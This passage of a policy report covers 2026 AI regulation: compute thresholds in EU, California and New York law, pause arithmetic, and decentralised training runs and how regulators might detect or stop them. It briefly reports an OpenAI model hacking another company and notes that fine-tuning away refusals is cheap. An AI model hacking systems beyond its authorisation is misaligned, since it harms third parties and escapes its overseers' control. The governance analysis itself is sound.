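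The suspicion is bipartisan. In the conservative *Washington Examiner*, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an oligopoly. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be a good one, and its cost to new entrants is better evidence of whether it is than its supporters' motives. If every developer must pay for the same audits, the expense may drive out a start-up but will hardly affect a company with billions in revenue.

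Officials can also use their power to command a few firms for their own purposes. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recalls that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary publicly celebrated when the June letter arrived. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

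Amazon's report gave officials a reason to act, so this does not prove retaliation. But officials published no standard for deciding which models to restrict, so outsiders could not rule it out. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and the possibility that the government might switch off its best product at any time was a serious risk for investors. A company in that position has good reason to please officials on matters unrelated to safety. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must write standards and a procedure for doing so.

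### The case that decentralisation helps the public

Some critics go further and argue that the public can steer AI better when development is spread widely, partly because regulators then have more evidence. If one company had the only capable model, a regulator would have little to compare it with. In June, researchers at a different company found the bypass, and comparisons with models from OpenAI and Moonshot gave some idea of how serious it was. Open-weight models allow even more scrutiny, because nobody needs the developer's permission to test them. That is how CAISI could correct DeepSeek's flattering account of V4 Pro.

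Competition also prevents any one firm from becoming so essential that a regulator can't act against it. If hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on a single model, a government could hardly order it switched off, however dangerous it turned out to be, and the developer would know this. The government could bear the effects of the June order because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's. Even so, Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

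The most ambitious part of the case concerns freedom from the state. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who must plan a protest overnight. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her questions and her government can demand them. She may also be unable to pay, because closed services usually require a card from a bank the provider trusts. A model on her laptop avoids these problems, and no official can switch it off. Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, and his examples include software for organising protests securely and for communicating when the internet goes down. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

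Howard makes a similar point about society as a whole. If only a few companies and agencies can use the strongest AI without restriction, they may become too powerful for anyone to control, including the voters whom regulators are supposed to serve.

Supporters of concentration can accept much of this. Rival evidence and alternative suppliers require several independent developers, but not thousands. Five closed American companies would provide most of the benefit, and regulators could still contact each of them by letter. However, alternatives also make orders less effective, because customers who can easily do without Fable can often get the same help elsewhere, whether that help is beneficial or harmful.

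Gladstein's argument is different because it requires models that governments cannot reach. Elected governments could not switch off these models any more than dictatorships could, and criminals could download them too. Howard answers that most people will use powerful models to create and protect, so defenders will outnumber attackers. That may be enough for software, where one defender's patch can protect millions of users, but it is much less reassuring for pathogens, where a single attacker might be enough to cause widespread harm.

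Gladstein's dissident gains real protection from her government but no say over which models developers build. She may well be running one designed by Alibaba, since its Qwen models are popular.

### Can a government slow everyone by slowing the leaders?

The pace of AI development is the hardest thing to steer through a few companies, and in late 2026 some of those companies asked for it to be steered. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, revealing that the company had delayed pre-training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, was to give Anthropic time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei also proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses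 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the access of an employee, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controlling the pace of frontier development as a whole.

The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

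Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In September he had told worried companies to slow down by themselves and let product liability discipline the industry, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The charge is somewhat persuasive against rules that would burden newcomers, but much less so against a delay that Anthropic imposed on itself while its competitors carried on. Liability applies after someone has been harmed, so it affects the pace of development only if companies fear the damages enough to slow down in advance.

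Simple arithmetic shows how much time a pause could buy. Suppose all the leaders stop for T months, and followers who are L months behind continue at unchanged speed. The followers reach the leaders' level after L months, and when the leaders restart,

remaining lead = L − T.

If followers are five months behind the leading developers, which is near the lower end of current estimates, a six-week pause by the leaders would reduce their lead to about 3.6 months. During a twelve-month pause, the followers would catch up after five months and be seven months ahead by the end.

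The pause also delays any capability that nobody has yet, but only by T or L, whichever is shorter, because after L months the followers have taken the leaders' place. If L is five months, a six-week pause delays such a capability by six weeks, and a twelve-month pause delays it by only five months.

The assumption of unchanged speed is too strong, since followers learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' outputs. Let s be the followers' speed during the pause as a fraction of their earlier speed. They now need L/s months to draw level, and

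remaining lead = L − sT.

At half speed they need ten months to catch up, so they are only one month ahead when a twelve-month pause ends. If s is below 5/12 (about 0.42), they do not catch up within the year.

In practice, followers would probably slow down gradually, because they could keep learning from models the leaders had already released. If they kept up full speed for three months and then dropped to half, they would catch up after seven months and finish two and a half months ahead. They would slow down less if the leaders paused training but kept releasing finished models, because followers would then have new models to learn from.

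When one company pauses, the relevant lag is its lead over its nearest rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause could use up a good part of a lead that short.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. Even if the lead were twelve months and every American developer obeyed a one-year pause, Chinese developers would catch up by the end of it if they kept up their speed. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably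 require an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States was serious. He would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the competition allowed.

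## Legal duties triggered by training compute

The June letter went to one company, but a statute has to work for companies the legislature doesn't yet know about, because the leading developers may change from year to year. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York therefore identify developers by how much compute they use to train a model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate its training compute before the model exists, because large runs take months of planning and a reserved block of chips. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to make this estimate before pre-training starts. The EU's AI Act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once they know they will cross the compute threshold. Tests of the finished model would come much later, when regulators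 would have less time to set conditions on its release.

Compute is also a single number that reflects both the size of a model and the amount of its training data, and calculating it doesn't require deciding what makes a model dangerous. When lawmakers took up the idea, compute tracked capability well, because the best models were mostly the ones trained with the most compute. Even Dean Ball, a policy writer who has long opposed compute thresholds, called the one in the 2023 executive order a plausible first draft. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the basic intention was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talking to the government.

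### Working out the number

The six-operations rule of thumb for pre-training can be written as

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses on each token, D is the number of training tokens and C is the total in FLOP. As a token passes forward through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

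| Model | N | D | C (FLOP) | EU line, 10²⁵ | California line, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-weight model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, wrongly placing the model far over the EU threshold. This sparse design, which Moonshot's K2 shares, is one way to build a large model while staying under a compute threshold.

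Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Under the Commission's guidelines, either estimate may be off by 30%, so a model honestly reported at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be just over the threshold. Training after pre-training also counts, so the figures in the table are slightly low.

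### Above the European lines

European law has two training-compute thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language, images or video. The provider must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy, although some open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. All three models in the table exceed this lower threshold.

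The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models, and classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from theft. These duties continue for as long as the model is in use. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption.

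The Act covers developers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market. When many people build a model together and the group has a coordinator, the European Commission will usually treat the coordinator as the provider, which gives the Commission someone to contact.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, ask a provider to recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine is three-quarters of that turnover. Models already on the market when the duties began, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

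### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts lives at immediate risk, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

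The heavier duties fall only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and report to the state about every three months on the dangers of models they use internally. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, compared with about $300 million in the EU for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

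California does not approve models before release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the state's law, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Requiring disclosure restricts release only weakly, but it gives a state with few experts of its own evidence to check.

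A law can miss serious incidents even when a model exceeds its compute threshold. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI model's hack of another company in July. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. A different compute threshold would not have changed this, probably because the law counts losing control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury.

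New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and revenue test. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and helping pay for the office that supervises them. Penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a similar law.

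Congress may override all three. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it. President Trump had already told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

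### When someone else modifies the model

Much decentralised development consists of modifying other people's models. The European Commission treats the modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the original training compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the model on almost 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one five-thousandth of that threshold. A modifier who exceeds the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

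If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. If DeepSeek had kept V3's training secret, the threshold for modifications to it might therefore have been about 33 times lower.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test today, but expects more to meet it as modifiers use more compute. Composer 2, which Cursor built by modifying K2.5, might meet it. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of K2.5's training compute, Cursor would have become a provider if it used more than about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the modification.

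In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission presents the high threshold as a benefit because it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden. That aim is reasonable, but dangerous changes can take little compute. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the threshold, which is a third of the model's original training compute. California's law also seems to leave out most developers who modify existing models, since it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

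### Capable models below the line

Kimi K2.5 was trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, while the much weaker GPT-4 is above it. Grok 4, which scores about the same as K2.5 on Epoch AI's index, is above the EU threshold and probably above California's too. A regulator that relied on compute alone would examine GPT-4, the weakest of the three models, and ignore K2.5, one of the two strongest.

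This is partly because reaching a given level of performance now takes less training compute. Eighteen months after GPT-4 appeared, Hyperdimensional cited models with 8 billion weights that matched GPT-4 on key benchmarks. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of what GPT-4 took.

Distillation widens the gap, because the EU's count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a small firm has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens and trains a student model with 30 billion weights on them. Generating the text takes about two operations per weight per token, or 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and training the student takes 1.8 × 10²³. The total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, even though training the teacher took nearly four times the threshold. If the firm makes the text public, it can also leave out the compute used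 to generate it.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says lawmakers later agreed to replace the compute-cost tests for developers with the $500 million revenue requirement. The distillation clause disappeared with that change, so a distiller whose own computing stays below 10²⁶ operations now has no duties under the Act.

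Compute used after training is even harder to bring under a threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was therefore going out of date before any state had adopted it. Later in September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that used the same threshold.

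Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they generate more reasoning before answering. Generating 100 million tokens on one problem with a model that has 37 billion active weights takes roughly 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, ignoring the extra computation needed for long texts. That is about two millionths of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A user with a modest budget can therefore get much better results from a model without moving it closer to a legal training-compute threshold.

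Counting the training itself has also become contentious. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run twice if it restarts from a saved version, and what happens once models keep learning while people use them. The EU guidelines answer some of these questions, but a state could answer them differently, and the same model might then be over the line in one place and under it in another. (Splitting a run between sites does not reduce the total, though it may make the run harder to detect.)

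### A fixed line catches more models each year

Some capable models fall below the threshold, while others exceed it simply because developers can afford larger training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. That is about 13 a year. At that pace, the total would reach only about 75 by the end of 2028, so even the low end of the forecast requires faster growth. That seems likely, given how fast spending on data centres has grown since June 2025.

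These are counts of models, and one company may train several, so the number of developers will grow more slowly than the number of models, but the burden on regulators still grows. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a government with few technical experts would spread them over many ordinary models, leaving them less time for frontier models.

### Other ways to choose who has duties

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold, which the Commission can do without a new act of the European Parliament. The threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to cover both K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. That would cover some small, capable developers, but also every developer of an unremarkable 70-billion-parameter model from 2024. The new threshold would also soon be too high, as training comes to require less compute.

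A relative threshold would instead rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and Moonshot would have been even further from triggering it. A price test has a similar effect: later drafts of SB 1047 added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million, so the compute needed to trigger the law would have risen as computing got cheaper.

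A single compute threshold cannot both keep pace with the leading developers and guard against a fixed danger, such as a model that can help make a pathogen. The threshold has to rise with the leading developers' training runs for the first purpose, but fall for the second as the dangerous capability takes less compute to train. California chose the first purpose in SB 53, which requires its Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions so that they still fit models at the frontier. In the law's findings, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

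Testing capabilities directly would treat small and large developers the same. The EU already has a version of this, because the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the duties then start only when the Commission notifies the provider, and by then thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model. The standard also rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model eight months behind them might never qualify, however much harm it could do.

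Another problem, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one is what brings it under the law. Regulators could do the testing themselves, but they would have to know the model exists, and a small developer has no duty to tell them.

They propose regulating companies instead of models. The law could, for example, cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. Companies change more slowly than models, so lawmakers would not have to keep revising the trigger. The law could also cover risks that do not come from any single model, such as weak protection of algorithmic secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind. A company might split itself up to stay under the limit, but courts have long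 experience with such evasion, and it would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier.

A spending test would probably work better than the revenue test in California and New York. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid the heavier duties, but a spending test would cover it. Requiring both high compute and high revenue also covers fewer developers than either test would alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers that apply when a developer meets any one of several conditions, which would cover more developers.

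No version of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is meant to cover small, capable developers. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Its whole research budget was certainly much larger, but other firms can now build on V3 for far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for regulating them. Strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They endorse only one measure without reservation, massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and they expect much of that defence to rely on frontier models.

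## Training spread over many sites and contributors

A compute threshold counts every operation in a training run, wherever it happens, but regulators still have to find the run and work out who is responsible for it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. A site that uses this much power is hard to hide, but regulators lose some of this advantage if a developer can spread the same work over many smaller sites, or over machines that belong to dozens of strangers.

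Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many parties supply the computers and how many locations the computers are in. Their examples are Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and INTELLECT-1, and the same two criteria also apply to several other runs.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 | GPT-4.5, Gemini 1.5, Orion-100B |
| Many parties | No known example | INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B, Pluralis-8B |

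Distributed training belongs in the top right cell and decentralised training in the bottom right. However, a run with many contributors can still have a company in charge. For example, only approved participants could join INTELLECT-1. When Kryś and colleagues wrote, no training system had become fully decentralised, though several groups were working towards it.

### Training over slow connections

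Chips in an ordinary training run share their results after every step, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days, so the full run of about 235,000 steps would take some 5,000 years.

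Low-communication training makes these exchanges much rarer. The best-known method, DiLoCo, repeats a four-part cycle:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site m trains its own copy on its own share of the data for H steps, ending with weights θₘ.
3. Each site sends out its change, θ − θₘ, and the system averages the changes.
4. Every site applies the averaged change to the starting weights, and the cycle begins again.

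In symbols, the new shared weights are

θ_new = θ − α × (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ),

where α sets how far to move. When α is 1, this is just the average of all the sites' weights. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, notes that the method gives much better models if each update also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

With H = 500, the sites exchange changes once every 500 steps, so they make 470 exchanges instead of 235,000. The 5,000-year run would then take about ten years, which is still far too long, so developers also compress what each site sends. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 14 bits per value instead of the usual 32. This cut the size of each exchange by a factor of 146. Participants recorded what they left out and added it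 to later rounds.

The model loses some quality because its copies drift apart between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's developers found only a small drop in quality with 500 steps between exchanges, but the drop grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralised one to reach the same quality.

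### What developers have trained this way

The compute figures below use the six-operations rule. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Computers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100 chips | 32.7% on MMLU (Llama 2 7B: 41.7%) |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | 24.2% on MMLU |
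| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 participants, open to anyone with eight B200 chips | 67.1% on MMLU (Llama 2 70B: 65.6%) |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributed nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards | Close to a centralised comparison run |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented chips in five US data centres | Stopped after two days |

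Covenant-72B is the strongest of these models. Lidin and colleagues found that it roughly matched two conventionally trained models of similar size, although its chat version scored 63.9% on school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for one of them. *ImportAI 449* (2026) points out that the other model, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Covenant-72B used a little over half as much compute as Llama 2 70B, but better training data could explain much of the difference.

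Anyone could join the Covenant run without permission, but few people could afford to. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model so each machine holds only some of its layers and a participant needs just one chip. The company tested this approach in the Orion-100B run, using chips it had rented. The model had more weights than Covenant-72B but was trained with about one seven-hundredth of the compute, so its size is a poor measure of what the run achieved.

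The Pluralis-8B training run also split the model, across machines run by real volunteers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that the run lasted 40 days, during which machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. It was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre. An earlier open run by Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards to train a 7.5-billion-weight model.

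Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has moved away from decentralised training. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes helped to train an existing open-weight model further with reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the original model, though the decentralised set-up may not be the cause. The company then trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.

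### How far behind the largest runs they are

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs on contributed computers had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest centralised runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for the frontier. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink four-fold each year and close in about five years (4⁵ = 1,024). Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half years.

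Epoch AI does not expect that to happen this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough hardware. The largest precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak rate, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. Bitcoin's equipment is worth some $30 billion, about the price of a data centre large enough for a frontier run. Epoch AI concludes from comparisons like these that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

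The 2026 runs in the table suggest slower growth. The biggest runs in Epoch AI's December estimate had reached about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another 20-fold increase would mean a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used less than a twentieth of that.

Large companies that spread training over their own sites do not face this gap. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96% of its single-site speed. The main reason to do this is electricity, since it may be easier to get power at ten sites than ten times as much at one. Even so, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

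### Finding a run without a large site

If developers no longer need one huge site for a large training run, regulators who watch only huge sites could miss some of these runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. It was right 95% of the time when the data centre cooperated, but it does worse when a developer spreads the training across several providers. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling.

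Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on the figures developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. So distributed training mainly threatens technical enforcement tools that governments have not built yet.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that a determined developer could train a frontier-level model without any site large enough to attract monitoring, though the extra cost makes this unattractive today. It proposes a registry of advanced chips that takes account of memory as well as speed, backed by whistleblower programmes, ordinary intelligence work and challenge inspections, in which officials visit a suspected site at short notice.

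In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) proposes going further. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He first suggests requiring monitoring for any cluster whose memory exceeds a set threshold. If that failed, governments could lower the threshold, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for hidden training runs. He would also restrict research into distributed training.

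Whistleblowers and inspections look like the best options, because they work however a developer arranges its hardware. A secret frontier training run still needs engineers, any of whom might report it. Lowering the size limit would bring in universities and small firms with no dangerous plans, and Barnett accepts that it would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Monitoring internet traffic would raise privacy problems for everyone, and he concedes that a competent adversary might evade it. A narrow ban on research would be hard to write, because companies use the same techniques to keep training going when machines fail.

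Training runs that need volunteers are much easier to find because they have to advertise. Pluralis showed the progress of its Pluralis-8B run and the locations of the participating machines on a public dashboard. A regulator could have followed the whole run, but would still have had to decide whom to contact about it.

### Who answers for a run, and who can stop it

Covenant-72B is a good example of how many candidates for regulation there can be. Covenant AI led the project and released the weights. At least 70 participants supplied the chips. The exact number is uncertain because the only record of them is a list of account numbers, which can change hands. A validator scored each participant's work on small samples of data and chose whose changes to the model went into each round. The participants earned tokens from Bittensor, a blockchain network, and exchanged their changes through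 storage at Cloudflare, an American internet company.

Under the European rules on joint projects, Covenant AI would probably count as the coordinator and therefore as the provider. But it left Bittensor a month after publishing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, still held authority over a supposedly decentralised system. Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments to Covenant's projects, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

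BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that other participants then restarted Covenant's three projects from public code, without a central operator. BlockEden sells services to blockchain developers, so it has an interest in the story. If its account is right, a regulator that had dealt with Covenant AI in March would have needed a new contact by May.

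Holding individual contributors responsible would be harder still. They supply computing power for a project someone else designed, and can hardly predict what the finished model will be able to do. In Pluralis-8B, each worker held only one of the model's seven sections.

Still, a government could probably have stopped either run. Avraham and colleagues write that Pluralis-8B "was not decentralized". The company's server gave each machine a short-lived credential, and Pluralis could exclude a machine by not renewing it. Only the company's own nodes averaged the weights, so an order to Pluralis would have ended the run.

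For Covenant-72B, a government could have approached Cloudflare or the leading validator. Templar, the Bittensor project that hosted the run, explains in *checkpoint one* that this validator maintains the saved copies of the model from which participants who join late start. The run might have resumed with different storage and another validator, because Covenant AI also published intermediate versions of the weights.

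Pursuing contributors one at a time would achieve very little. Covenant-72B had about 24 active participants at any moment and used the work of about 17, so a replacement was usually ready. If police shut down one machine, they would do no more damage to such a run than an owner who switched it off for the night.

A fully peer-to-peer training run would have no company server or chosen validator to shut down. Machines would join without approval, check one another's work through cryptographic proofs and average their weights directly. Kryś and colleagues report that people building these networks recognise the lack of a way to shut them down as a problem but have no clear solution. Somebody would still have to choose the data, design the model and release the software, and a government could reach that person before training began. After that, the organiser might be no more able to stop the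 run than anyone else.

### What still limits these runs

Spreading a training run over many sites does not reduce the amount of hardware it needs, and usually requires slightly more to make up for lost quality. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful for the foreseeable future. Consumer graphics cards weaken that argument only slightly so far. At their pace, the volunteers who trained Pluralis-8B would have needed about 89 years to match the compute used to train GPT-4.

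Leading companies can also adopt any method that works. Google DeepMind tested its latest version of DiLoCo in a simulation of 2.4 million chips that sometimes broke down. The system spent 40% of its time on useful work when the chips formed a single group, and 86% when they were split into 16 groups that could each continue without the others. These gains help the companies that already own the most chips, and governments can still give those companies orders.

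Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised training by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do. By that standard, pre-training on contributed computers adds very little risk today, because anyone can download models from Moonshot or Alibaba that are much stronger than Covenant-72B. It would matter more if those companies stopped publishing their weights. Volunteers could then keep producing open models, and regulators would have to assume that everyone had access to models at least that capable.

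Training across many sites also has benefits to weigh against that risk. Car makers, for instance, could train a shared model on their vehicles' driving records without handing the records to a central company. Data could also stay in its own country, which might make international projects easier.

Further training of existing models may spread to contributed computers sooner than pre-training. Separate machines can generate the practice attempts for reinforcement learning without fast links between them, as they did for Composer 2. In INTELLECT-2, the contributed machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. A group that starts from a strong open-weight model can skip pre-training, the stage for which volunteers have the most trouble finding enough chips.

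## What regulators can still do after model weights are published

A team building on a strong open-weight model needs only a copy from the developer, and governments have few ways to get copies back. This became a pressing problem in Washington in July 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3. Officials discussed making American hosts liable for Chinese models, using procurement rules against the models and putting their developers on a trade blacklist, but Americans could still download K3 in early December.

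### What publication changes

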